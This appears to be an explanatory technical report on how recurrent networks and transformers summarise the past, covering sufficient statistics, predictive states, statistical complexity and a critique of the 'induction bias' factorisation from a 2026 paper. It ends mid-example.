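# Hidden State as a Minimal Sufficient Statistic: Inductive Bias in Neural Sequence Models

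## What are hidden states, inductive biases and sufficient statistics?

A neural sequence model is a network that reads an ordered series of items, such as the words of a text, and predicts what comes next. Recurrent neural networks compress what they have read into one vector of fixed size, the hidden state, and update it as each item arrives. Transformers, the design behind most current large language models, keep a record for every item and can use all of these records at every step. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference changes how a network learns. A recurrent network can store the past only in its hidden state, so training pushes it to incorporate each item on arrival, and it then needs far fewer examples than a transformer on tasks that consist of tracking a changing state. The paper describes the hidden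 state as a minimal sufficient statistic, a term from classical statistics for the smallest summary of some data that keeps everything relevant.

### Predicting one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model's job is to assign a probability to a whole sequence of tokens x_1, …, x_T. The chain rule of probability breaks that job into steps:

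p(x_1, …, x_T) = p(x_1) × p(x_2 | x_1) × … × p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})

The bar means "given". The rule is an identity, so it holds for every distribution. Each factor is the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones. A model that can compute these factors can assign a probability to any text, and it can write text by repeatedly drawing a token and appending it. Engineers train the model by running it over real text and adjusting its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next.

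The problem is that the part after the bar keeps getting longer. The oldest solution is to look back only a few tokens and keep a table of how often each token follows each short context, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the context. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) uses H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* as practice data, with 173,428 characters and a vocabulary of 28. A table of all five-character strings would need 28^5 entries, about 17 million, or roughly a hundred for every character in the book. Neural networks replace the table with a function that has a fixed number of weights and can take a past of any length. There are three main ways to build such a function.

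### Three ways to use the past

A recurrent network computes

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

and reads its prediction for x_{t+1} from h_t alone. In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state by one weight matrix and the new token's vector by another, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A further matrix turns h_t into a score for every item in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The network uses the same matrices at every step, so a longer sequence needs no more weights. The LSTM (long short-term memory) network of 1997 is the best-known refinement. It adds gates that regulate how much of the old state survives each step.

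The equation alone does not force the network to summarise. Zhang and colleagues point out that, with a sufficiently powerful f, the state could simply store everything seen so far. But in a real network the vector has a fixed width and its entries have finite precision, so the state must lose some information over a long enough sequence.

At each position, a transformer's attention mechanism computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To predict the token after position t, it compares the query at t with the keys at positions 1 to t, converts the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. The model repeats this in parallel and in successive layers. The keys and values of earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so a program that generates text stores them in a key-value cache, which gains an entry in every layer with each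 new token. This memory is a list in which no entry has to summarize the ones before it. When a prediction requires a running total, the model can recompute it from the list each time.

Transformers also train faster. During training the whole text is available in advance, and a transformer can process all its positions at once, while a classic recurrent network cannot start on step t until it has finished step t−1. Linear recurrent models, many of which go by the name of state-space models, get around this by making the update linear in the state:

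h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + b_t

Here A_t is a matrix and b_t a vector, and both may depend on the input but not on the state. Two such steps combine into one step of the same form, since h_2 = (A_2 A_1) h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2). A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so cover 1,024 steps in ten rounds. Mamba and Gated DeltaNet belong to this family. Ebrahimi and colleagues test an especially simple member, h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t−1}, in which each input token selects a matrix.

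### Inductive bias

Two networks can fit the same training data perfectly and still make different predictions on new inputs. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner generalize from its data in one way rather than another. Tom Mitchell's standard 1980 definition, quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from consistency with the examples.

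Some such basis is unavoidable, as a small case shows. Suppose the inputs are the eight strings of three bits, and the training data give the correct yes-or-no label for six of them. The other two strings can be labeled in four ways, all equally consistent with the data. Whatever the learner guesses, one of the four labelings agrees with it on both strings, two agree on one string and one agrees on neither, so its average accuracy is 50%. David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states it as the result that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all binary classification problems. A learner that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a working definition of a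 learner's inductive bias as the set of functions it tends to arrive at when it extrapolates from limited data.

The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds, because it averages over every conceivable problem and nearly all of those are noise. Goldblum and colleagues measure this by compression. At most one string in about 524,000 can be compressed by 20 or more bits, yet real datasets compress heavily. They also find that language models favour simple sequences even with random weights. They argue that one flexible learner with a general preference for simplicity can therefore handle many kinds of problem without a bias tailored to each. This challenges the view that recurrence matters, because if "update the state one step at a time" is the simplest rule that fits the data, a transformer might find it too.

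The case for recurrence rests on a narrower preference, called the step-by-step state-update bias, which favors updating the state with each input as it arrives. Ebrahimi and colleagues call it "induction bias", after the induction step in a mathematical proof, which carries a result from one case to the next. They reason that a recurrent network cannot go back and recompute, and that saving an input for later takes up room in the state, so it is easier to use the input at once. A single-step rule learned on one part of a sequence then works on every other part.

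A trained network's bias can come from its architecture or from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the training error. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, separated the two for small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used a sampling method from statistical physics to estimate how many of the weight settings that classify every training image correctly reach each level of accuracy on new images. The most common level is what someone would get by drawing weights at random until a network fit the training images, so it reflects the architecture without gradient descent.

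With 30 handwritten digits as training data, their basic network reached 28.5% accuracy this way. Guessing among ten digits gives 10%, so the architecture alone supplied a useful bias. Gradient descent reached 58.7% on the same data. With 600 digits, the accuracies were 75.0% and 88.5%, respectively. The gap also narrowed with more data in most, but not all, of their other comparisons. These were image networks of an unusual kind, so the percentages are not evidence about recurrent models. The pattern is still relevant to studies of how few examples a model needs, because they use small datasets, where the training procedure made the most difference.

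The choice of optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights, also affects what a network learns. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task in succession. The network forgot less of the earlier versions when trained with the optimiser Shampoo than with two common alternatives, and its representation occupied fewer dimensions, even from the same starting weights. They conclude that arguments about what an architecture can express give an incomplete picture of what it will learn. So when a recurrent network learns something from less data than a transformer, the result depends on both the architecture and the training procedure.

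### Sufficient statistics

Ronald Fisher introduced sufficiency in the early 1920s to describe summaries of data that keep all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. For sequence models, the unknown quantity of interest is the future, so a sufficient statistic of the past is a function of the history that predicts the future as well as the whole history does.

Suppose a coin lands heads with the same unknown probability θ on every toss. A record of n tosses with S heads then has probability θ^S (1−θ)^(n−S), whatever the order of the results. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable when every reordering is equally probable, and *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) treats exchangeability as the forecaster's judgement that the order of the draws is uninformative. For such a sequence of tosses, the pair (n, S) is sufficient,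 as *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) notes, and S alone is enough if n is known. The equivalent condition in *Extendable MDL* (2013) is that the forecast depends on the past only through its average.

Ten tosses can give seven heads in 120 different orders, and all of them lead to the same forecast. If every value of θ seemed equally plausible at the outset, the probability of heads on the next toss is (S+1)/(n+2), which here is (7+1)/(10+2), or two in three.

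The full record of the ten tosses is also sufficient, since it discards nothing, but it has 1,024 possible values, while the count of heads has only 11. A sufficient statistic is minimal if one can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, which means that it keeps only the distinctions needed for prediction. The count is minimal, but the record is not, because one cannot compute the record from the count.

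"The future" here means all the tosses still to come, not only the next one. The probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 both before any tosses and after one head and one tail. But the probability that the next two tosses are both heads is 1/3 in the first situation and 3/10 in the second, because seeing one head and one tail makes a heavily weighted coin less likely. A summary that held only the next-toss probability would not distinguish the two situations.

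Sufficiency also depends on how the data are generated. If a coin tends to repeat its last result, heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads call for different forecasts even though they contain the same number of heads. The count is no longer sufficient, so the forecaster has to remember the last toss. Predictive states, the subject of the next section, extend the idea of a minimal summary to data from any source.

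We can update the coin summary recurrently, without looking at the earlier tosses: (n, S) becomes (n+1, S+1) after heads and (n+1, S) after tails. A recurrent network could carry this pair as its hidden state. Another network, with a large enough hidden state, could store every toss and count the heads each time it makes a prediction. Both networks would make identical predictions, so we couldn't tell them apart by their outputs on coin tosses.

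### The running example: adding numbers modulo m

State tracking means computing the current state of a system from a sequence of updates. Ebrahimi and colleagues study it with modular addition. The input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to m−1, and the answer is the remainder when their sum is divided by m. For m = 5 and the list 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the running remainders are 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, so the answer is 0. With m = 2 the task is parity, which means deciding whether the number of ones is odd or even. Following a chess board through a series of moves, or a program variable through a series of assignments, is also state tracking, but with modular addition no knowledge of chess or code can affect the result, and the experimenter can vary the number of states and the length of the list separately.

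The running remainder is a minimal sufficient statistic for this task. It is sufficient because the final answer depends on the earlier numbers only through their remainder, and minimal because two lists with different remainders give different answers whenever the same numbers follow both. A sequence of 20 zeros and ones can take 1,048,576 forms. Forecasting a coin of unknown weight requires only the count of ones, which has 21 possible values, while computing parity requires only whether that count is odd, which has two.

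All three designs can in principle do the sum. A recurrent network can hold the remainder and update it. A linear recurrent model can do this exactly if its state is a list of m entries with a single 1 marking the current remainder, and the matrix for input x moves that 1 along by x places, wrapping round at the end. A transformer can do the same if it writes down each remainder as it goes, but it could also add all the numbers at once and reduce the total at the end, without forming the intermediate remainders.

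For m = 5 and a list of 20 numbers, there are 5^20 possible histories, or about 95 trillion. But there are only five states, and a table of 25 transitions, one for each pairing of a state with an input, is enough to compute the answer for every history. A learner that finds this table has to get only 25 entries right, instead of learning a separate answer for each history, so a bias towards the table should greatly reduce the training data needed. The rest of this report is about whether recurrent networks have that bias, and whether it still helps when the task is real text instead of arithmetic.

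## What is the smallest summary of the past that predicts the future?

The count of heads is the smallest sufficient summary for a coin of unknown weight, and the running remainder is the smallest for modular addition. In 1989 the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young published a rule that finds such a summary for any random source of symbols. The rule puts two histories in the same class if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow, however far ahead. These classes are the source's predictive states, which Crutchfield and Young called causal states.

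In symbols, two histories u and v are equivalent, written u ~ v, when

Pr(F | u) = Pr(F | v) for every future event F

and the predictive state ε(u) is the class that contains u. A coin of known weight has one predictive state, because nothing in its past changes the forecast. A source that repeats a cycle of seven symbols has seven, one for each position in the cycle. The coin of unknown weight has one for each pair (n, S) of tosses and heads, so the rule recovers the summary from the previous section.

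Shalizi (2016), in *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes*, counts at least six independent versions of the idea, the oldest by the philosopher Wesley Salmon in the 1960s and the most general by the probabilist Frank Knight in 1975. The physicist Peter Grassberger disputes that Crutchfield and Young were first, citing his own 1986 paper.

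As with the coin of unknown weight, two histories can give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for later ones. A source that repeatedly emits two fair random bits and then a 1 has three predictive states but only two different forecasts for the next symbol. The two random positions share a forecast, but the first is followed by another random bit and the second by a 1. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, describe the classes as the result of repeated splitting. Histories are grouped by their forecast for one symbol, then the groups are split by the forecast for two symbols, then for three, until no group splits further.

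### Why the states are sufficient, minimal and unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the predictive states are the minimal sufficient statistic of the past. They assumed that the source's probabilities are known exactly and do not change over time, and that the symbols come from a discrete set.

Sufficiency follows from the definition. Every history in a class gives the same distribution over futures, so knowing the class allows the same forecast as knowing the whole history. Shalizi also cites a theorem of David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick that a sufficient statistic is enough to carry out the best strategy under any loss function. A forecaster can therefore choose the summary before knowing how the forecasts will be scored.

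The states also update step by step. Suppose u ~ v and the next symbol is a. Then the longer histories ua and va must be equivalent too. To see this, take any future event F and consider the compound event "a, and then F". It is itself a future event, so it has the same probability after u as after v. Splitting each side into two factors gives

Pr(a | u) × Pr(F | ua) = Pr(a | v) × Pr(F | va)

Since u ~ v, the factors Pr(a | u) and Pr(a | v) are equal, and if a can occur at all they cancel. What remains is Pr(F | ua) = Pr(F | va) for every F, which is the definition of ua ~ va. So there is a function T with

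ε(ua) = T(ε(u), a)

This has the same form as the recurrent network's update, h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t). It also means that once a predictive state discards a detail, no later symbol can make that detail matter again.

Not every sufficient summary of the past is one a recurrent network can carry, because the network must compute each new summary from only the previous one and the next symbol. For example, a summary might consist of the predictive state plus the symbol seen ten steps ago. It is sufficient because it contains the predictive state, but updating it requires the symbol seen nine steps ago, which it does not contain.

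The sequence of predictive states is a Markov chain, even when the sequence of symbols is not. This means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, because the current state determines the probabilities of the next symbol, and the state and symbol together determine the next state.

To show that ε is minimal, let η be any sufficient statistic. If η takes the same value on u and v, it gives the same forecast for both, so u ~ v and ε(u) = ε(v). Therefore ε is a function of η, and other sufficient statistics can only add distinctions. *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines* (Travers and Crutchfield, 2011) gives an example of a four-state machine that produces sequences in which 1s alternate with random bits. Its states form two pairs, and both states in a pair have the same distribution over futures, so merging each pair leaves the two predictive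 states.

Minimality makes the statistic essentially unique. Any two minimal sufficient statistics can be computed from each other, so they divide the histories into the same classes and differ only in the names of those classes, except possibly on a set of histories with total probability zero.

The summary here is the smallest one that predicts the whole future. Predicting only the next symbol can sometimes take fewer classes. For the source that emits two random bits and then a 1, the two classes "a random bit is next" and "a 1 is next" are enough. But this summary can't always be updated from its current value and the new symbol. If the class is "a random bit is next" and that bit arrives, the next symbol could be either another random bit or the 1.

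### Statistical complexity

The number of predictive states is a crude measure of memory, because a source may visit some of them very rarely. Statistical complexity takes this into account. If the source is in state i a fraction p_i of the time, its statistical complexity is the entropy of those fractions:

C = Σ p_i log₂(1/p_i)

C is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to identify the current state. A cycle of eight symbols has a complexity of 3 bits.

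Modular addition needs a small change because the numbers in the list are inputs, which we don't need to forecast. Shalizi describes the version for systems with inputs, which groups histories by how the system responds to any further inputs. For modular addition, the states are the remainders. If the inputs are uniformly random, the five remainders for m = 5 are equally common and the complexity is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

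Complexity is different from randomness. The usual measure of randomness is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given the entire past. A fair coin has the highest entropy rate possible for a two-symbol source, 1 bit per toss, but its complexity is zero.

Shalizi knows of no proof that a source with low complexity is easy to learn, and he suspects that the claim is false in general. Suppose two sources are both very complex, but one is certain to produce some event that the other never produces. A learner who knows that the data come from one of these two only has to wait to see whether the event occurs. Shalizi allows that complexity and difficulty of learning might still be linked for learners that start with no such shortlist and have to reject simpler models first. The theorems above concern a known source, so they do not determine how many examples a network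 needs.

### A finite state with an unlimited memory

The even process can be predicted with very little memory, even though no fixed window of recent symbols is enough. It produces 0s and 1s, and every run of 1s between two 0s has even length. A two-state machine generates it. In state A, the machine emits a 0 and stays in A or emits a 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. The machine is therefore in B exactly when it is halfway through a pair of 1s.

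An observer who has seen at least one 0 can tell the state from whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even (A) or odd (B). A 0 can come next only in A, so the two cases have different futures and there are two predictive states. Tracking this parity is the modular addition task with m = 2 and a reset at every 0.

No window of fixed length always gives the same forecast. If an observer sees only the last ten symbols and all of them are 1s, the run may have begun an even or an odd number of steps before the window, so the parity is unknown. The probability of being in A is then 2/3, the same as before looking. A ten-symbol window is all 1s one time in 32, and a twenty-symbol window one time in 1,024. This probability never reaches zero, however long the window. Mahoney, Ellison and Crutchfield (2009), in *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes*, describe the process as, in effect,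 an infinite-order Markov process.

The long-run fractions of time come from balancing the flow between the states. The machine enters B only from A, half the time it is there, so B's share is half of A's. The shares are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, which gives

C = (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits

The next symbol is a fair coin toss in A and certain in B, so the entropy rate is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × 0 = 2/3 of a bit per symbol.

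Mahoney and colleagues compare the even process with the golden mean process, in which no two 0s occur in a row. After a 1, either symbol is equally likely, and after a 0 the next symbol must be a 1. The two processes have the same statistical complexity, 0.918 bits, and the same entropy rate, 2/3 of a bit per symbol, but a window of one symbol is enough to predict the golden mean process. Statistical complexity measures how much a predictor must store, not how far back that information comes from. A transformer that reads only recent tokens could predict the golden mean process optimally but would sometimes fail on the even process, while a recurrent network needs one bit of state for either.

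In the even process, a single 0 reveals the state, but some sources never reveal it with certainty. Travers and Crutchfield consider two coins with different biases, tossed alternately, where the observer doesn't know which coin goes first. Any finite run of heads and tails is possible either way, so the observer can never be certain. They use an earlier result that the observer's doubt still shrinks exponentially with the number of symbols seen. The result applies to every finite machine, including this one, in which the state and the emitted symbol determine the next state and no two states give the same probabilities to future sequences. They prove that if every state of such a machine can be reached from every other, its states are the predictive states of the process it produces.

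### A two-state source with infinitely many predictive states

The even process has as many predictive states as its machine has states, but a small change to the machine makes the two numbers differ. In the changed machine, state A always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. State B either emits a 1 and stays in B or emits a 0 and returns to A, also with equal probability.

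A 0 shows that the machine has just returned to A, but a 1 does not reveal the state, because the machine emits a 1 both when it stays in A and when it moves to B. The source is non-unifilar, meaning that the current state and the emitted symbol together do not always determine the next state. The observer can only hold a belief state, a probability distribution over the machine's internal states given what has been observed.

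With two states, the belief is a single number b, the probability that the machine is in B. Bayes' rule gives the update after another 1:

- The machine emits a 1 and ends in A with probability (1 − b)/2.
- It emits a 1 and ends in B with probability (1 − b)/2 + b/2 = 1/2.
- The total probability of a 1 is 1 − b/2, so the new belief is (1/2)/(1 − b/2) = 1/(2 − b).

Just after a 0, the belief in B is b = 0. After n ones in a row it is n/(n+1), which gives 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Only B can emit a 0, and it does so half the time, so the chance that the next symbol is a 0 is n/(2(n+1)). This chance is 0 right after a 0, then rises through 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8, approaching 1/2 without reaching it.

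Every value of n gives a different forecast, so each one is a separate predictive state. The smallest exact predictor of this two-state machine therefore has infinitely many states. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, study a general version of this source. In this case, their formula for the share of time spent at count n gives (n+1)/2^(n+2), or 1/4, 1/4, 3/16, 1/8 and so on. The entropy of this distribution is about 2.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for the two-state machine, which spends half its time in each state.

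Using the two-state machine to measure how predictable the source is also gives the wrong result. Given the machine's true state, the next symbol is certain in A and a fair coin toss in B, so the average uncertainty is half a bit per symbol. The true entropy rate is about 0.678 bits per symbol, because an observer sees only the symbols and is usually unsure of the state. Marzen and Crutchfield trace this problem back to Blackwell's work in the 1950s.

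The belief has infinitely many possible states, but two numbers are enough to represent it, so a network of fixed size can still track it. Let a and b now be unnormalised weights for A and B, starting at (1, 0) after a 0. Reading a 1 changes them to (a/2, a/2 + b/2), and reading a 0 changes them to (b/2, 0). After three 1s the weights are 1/8 and 3/8, so B's share is 3/4, as it should be. Each symbol multiplies the pair by a fixed matrix, as in h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t−1}, the simple linear recurrent model that Ebrahimi and colleagues test, with a division at the end to turn weights into probabilities. For a source with k internal states, k numbers are enough.

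The weights shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. A real computer has finite precision, so it has to rescale them and can distinguish only finitely many beliefs. This is a mild problem here because the count of 1s is below ten 99.4% of the time. A later section covers the evidence on whether trained networks come to hold belief states.

A belief state is always sufficient, because the machine's future depends only on its current state and the belief contains everything the observations reveal about that state. It is not always minimal, because two internal states can have the same distribution over future outputs, as in the four-state machine for alternating 1s and random bits. Tracking their probabilities separately then adds information that doesn't improve any forecast.

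### Why generating can take less memory than predicting

A program that only has to produce sequences with the right probabilities can toss its own coin to choose between A and B, so it never has to work out its state from the symbols. A predictor can't see those tosses. It must compute its state from the observed past, which may not determine the program's internal state.

Generating a sequence can take less memory than predicting it, even for very simple sources. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, examine a source that is almost a fair coin but repeats its last symbol slightly more often than not. A predictor has to store the last symbol, which takes a full bit however weak the tendency to repeat. A generator can store less by using three states. One produces fair coin tosses and is occupied most of the time, and the other two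 account for the tendency to repeat. If the source repeats itself 55% of the time, this generator stores about 0.57 bits. Ruebeck and colleagues found an even smaller one, with only two states, and showed that it is the smallest possible.

There is also a floor. The excess entropy E of a source is the information that its past carries about its future, measured in bits. *Spectral Simplicity of Apparent Complexity, Part I* (2017) gives the ordering

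E ≤ memory needed to generate ≤ memory needed to predict

For the even process, E equals the statistical complexity, 0.918 bits, so no generator can be smaller than the predictor. For the golden mean process, E is only about 0.25 bits, which does not rule out a smaller generator.

A language model generates text by sampling from its own next-token predictions, so it needs as much memory as a predictor does. The process that originally produced the text being predicted may have been far simpler internally than the best predictor of that text.

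### Automata, tests and imperfect memories

Computer scientists have a version of this construction without probabilities. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, changes state according to a fixed table, and accepts or rejects the string at the end. For a given set of strings, two strings are equivalent if adding the same symbols to the end of both always gives either two strings in the set or two outside it. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s that a finite automaton can recognise the set exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes, and that the smallest such automaton has one state per class. For lists of numbers whose sum is divisible by 5, there are five classes, one for each remainder. For strings with equally many a's and b's, there are infinitely many, one for each possible difference between the counts, so no finite automaton can recognise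 this set.

Travers and Crutchfield describe predictive states as the probabilistic extension of these automata. The two-state source above can produce any string without adjacent 0s, and an automaton can check that rule with two working states, but tracking the probability of each continuation takes infinitely many states.

Predictive state representations, due to Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh, replace hidden states with a list of probabilities for selected future events, known as tests. In the two-state source one test is enough, because the probability that the next symbol is a 0 determines the belief, and therefore the probabilities of all future symbols. The source that emits two random bits and then a 1 needs a second test, about the symbol after next. These representations are appealing because every number in the state refers to something observable, so a learner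 can check it against data. Shalizi regards them as equivalent to the predictive-state construction and to Herbert Jaeger's observable operator models, which emphasize the update function.

All of these demand perfect prediction. The information bottleneck, introduced by Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek, drops that requirement and puts a price on memory. It looks for the summary that maximises

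(information the summary carries about the future) − β × (information it keeps about the past)

The number β is how many bits of prediction a bit of memory must add to be worth storing. As β approaches zero, prediction becomes all that matters and the best summary approaches the minimal sufficient statistic. When β is 1 or more, nothing is worth storing, because a summary cannot carry more information about the future than about the past.

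The two-state source shows how steep the tradeoff can be. Suppose a predictor counts the 1s since the last 0 up to some cap and treats all longer runs alike. It can still update its count one symbol at a time, and it predicts as well as that count allows.

| Largest count kept | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty about the next symbol (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no memory) | 0 | 0.8113 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.6887 |
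| 2 | 1.50 | 0.6800 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 0.6784 |
| no cap | 2.71 | 0.6779 |

A predictor that remembers only whether the last symbol was a 0 gets more than nine tenths of the possible improvement. One that counts to three comes within 0.0006 bits of the infinite predictor. If the bottleneck's "future" is only the next symbol, a cap of 1 is the best in the table at a penalty of β = 0.1, and a cap of 2 is the best at β = 0.01. Noisier or better-designed summaries might do slightly better than capped counters at the same penalty.

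How quickly the returns diminish depends on the source. *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017) considers versions in which A and B have different probabilities of staying in the same state. The belief then converges exponentially as the run of 1s gets longer, so long runs soon lead to nearly the same belief. When the probabilities are equal, as they are here, the belief's distance from its limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

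## What does the factorisation over the hidden state say, and what does it leave out?

Ebrahimi and colleagues define their "induction bias" with one equation about the next token x_{t+1}, the tokens before it and the hidden state h_t:

p(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t, h_t) = p(x_{t+1} | h_t)

Once the hidden state h_t is known, the earlier tokens add nothing to the prediction of x_{t+1}. The paper also describes h_t as a minimal sufficient statistic for determining x_{t+1}. This is the formal definition of the step-by-step state-update bias, and it accompanies the verbal argument from the first section that a network that cannot look back can more easily use each token on arrival than save it for later.

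The equation is much weaker than the argument. It holds for many models that have no such preference, including transformers.

### The model's probabilities and the data's

The letter p can stand for the probabilities that the network computes or for the true probabilities in the data.

If p is the network's own distribution, the equation holds for every recurrent network, whatever its weights. The network computes its forecast only from h_t, so two histories that lead to the same h_t get the same forecast. A network with random weights satisfies the equation, and so does one that sets h_t to zero at every step regardless of the text.

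If p is the true distribution, the equation means that h_t is sufficient for predicting the next token. Training has to produce this property and may fail to. Take the even process from the previous section, in which every run of 1s between two 0s has even length, and suppose that a network's state records only the last symbol. After a 1, the network's best forecast is a 1/4 chance of a 0. Given the full history, the true chance of a 0 is 1/2 if the number of 1s since the last 0 is even, and zero if it is odd. Here the equation holds exactly for the network's own probabilities but not for the true ones.

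An inductive bias is a preference for some solutions over others, and neither reading describes one. The first is a fact about the architecture that holds before training, and the second describes a successful result without explaining why a learner would reach it.

A sufficient hidden state does not guarantee good forecasts. Wang and Dai (2026), in *From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation*, study a receiver that uses a message only to make predictions. They divide the receiver's excess error into parts due to information the message lost, information that arrived in a form the receiver's type of predictor cannot use, and information that such a predictor could use but the trained one does not. We can treat the hidden state as the message and the output layer as the receiver. For example, if h_t stores 20 bits in 20 separate entries, it contains their parity, but a linear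 output layer can't compute parity from such entries, even for two bits.

This matters for the verbal argument because the LSTM and the simple linear recurrent model that Ebrahimi and colleagues tested each have one recurrent layer followed by a linear output layer, so all the adding had to happen inside the recurrent update.

### Is there room to put the work off?

The argument also assumes that saving tokens for later takes up scarce room in the hidden state, but the states in these experiments had plenty. The longest lists contained 30 numbers below 100, or about 199 bits. The LSTM's hidden vector has 768 entries, which could hold more than 24,000 bits at the usual 32 bits each.

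A single entry could even hold a list of 20 bits. The entry v starts at 1 and becomes 2v + x whenever a bit x arrives. The bits 1, 0, 1 give 3, then 6, then 13, which is 1101 in binary, a leading 1 followed by the list. A 32-bit floating-point number represents every whole number up to 2^24 exactly, so it can store v after 20 bits, when v is still below 2^21. The update is linear in the pair (v, 1), so a linear recurrent model could perform it.

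A recurrent network must therefore store what it will need, but it does not have to add up the numbers as they arrive. Whether it will do so depends on which solution training finds more easily. Only experiments can settle that, and the next section covers them.

### Three conditions

The equation is not specific to recurrent networks either. It holds trivially if h_t is the entire history, and it also holds for a transformer. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) uses "hidden state" for the vector that a transformer's final layer produces at each position. The output layer's only input is this vector, so the transformer's forecast depends on the past only through it, as an LSTM's does.

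What distinguishes a recurrent network is a combination of three conditions:

- **Read-out.** The forecast for the next token depends on the history only through h_t.
- **Update.** One fixed rule computes the next state from the current state and the next token: h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_{t+1}).
- **Size.** The state stays within a fixed size, however long the sequence.

The equation expresses only the read-out condition. The entire history also meets the update condition, because appending a token is a fixed rule, but the history grows without limit. A transformer's final-layer vector has a fixed size but fails the update condition, because the next vector is computed from the keys and values of all earlier positions. Two texts with the same h_t can therefore have different vectors after the same next token.

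The key-value cache meets the update condition. Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, write the state of a general recurrent layer as a matrix with g(t) rows after t tokens. An ordinary recurrent network has g(t) = 1, while a transformer has g(t) = t because each step applies the same rule, which adds one row of keys and one of values. In this sense a transformer is a recurrent network whose state grows with each token.

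One very simple transformer does not need a growing cache. *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) uses the fact that a single layer without position information depends on the history only through the proportions of the different tokens in it. A table of token counts, together with the latest token, could therefore replace the cache, just as the count of heads summarises the tosses of a coin of unknown weight. Counts are not enough with more layers, because the keys and values in a higher layer also depend on the context in which each token appeared.

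Engineers can also cap the cache after training. Oren and colleagues deleted the entry with the lowest attention score whenever the cache was full. They tested three families of language models with about seven billion weights each on full-length books. With room for 512 tokens instead of 4,096, the models' perplexity, a standard measure of next-token error, stayed within 0.4 points of its original value. On questions about scientific papers, the models needed about half of the full cache to come close to their original score. In both cases the cache met all three conditions, but the procedure only discarded entries and never combined two into one.

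Sliding-window attention, which keeps only the keys and values of the last w tokens, is the clearest case. It meets all three conditions, since a fixed rule adds the newest entry and drops the oldest, but it cannot keep a running total. Stacking L layers extends its reach to only L(w − 1) positions back, so it fails on a long enough run of 1s in the even process. Besides the three conditions, the step-by-step state-update bias therefore also requires an update rule that can learn to merge the new token into the old state.

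### From the next token to the whole future

The read-out and update conditions are much stronger together than separately. Suppose that a recurrent network gives the true probability of the next token after every possible history. Write g(h, a) for the probability it gives to token a when its state is h. If the history u leads to state h, the probability that the next two tokens are a and then b is

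Pr(ab | u) = Pr(a | u) × Pr(b | ua) = g(h, a) × g(f(h, a), b)

The first step is the chain rule. The second uses the read-out condition for each factor and the update condition to find the state after ua. The result contains h but not u, so ab has the same probability after any two histories with the same state. Each further token adds another factor of the same kind, so the state determines the probability of every continuation and is therefore sufficient for the whole future.

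*Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences*, by Shalizi and Shalizi, states this result for discrete sequences, and Teoh and colleagues prove a version for neural networks. In control theory, *Informed POMDP* (2023) builds on a parallel theorem that a summary of the past is enough for choosing the best actions if it updates recursively and predicts the next reward and observation for each action.

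The previous section showed that the predictive state can be computed from any sufficient statistic. If a recurrent network predicts the next token perfectly, the predictive state must therefore be computable from h_t, even if the network was trained only to predict the next token. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019) rely on this link in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, where they train recurrent networks to predict the next observation and then extract approximate predictive states from them.

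### Why the next token is not enough without the update

The conclusion fails without the update condition, as it did for the source that emits two random bits and then a 1. The detail that a next-token summary omits can also stay irrelevant for much longer. For example, a source might emit fair random bits, but with a 1% chance at each step of instead emitting a query mark, followed by the parity of all the bits so far, and then stopping.

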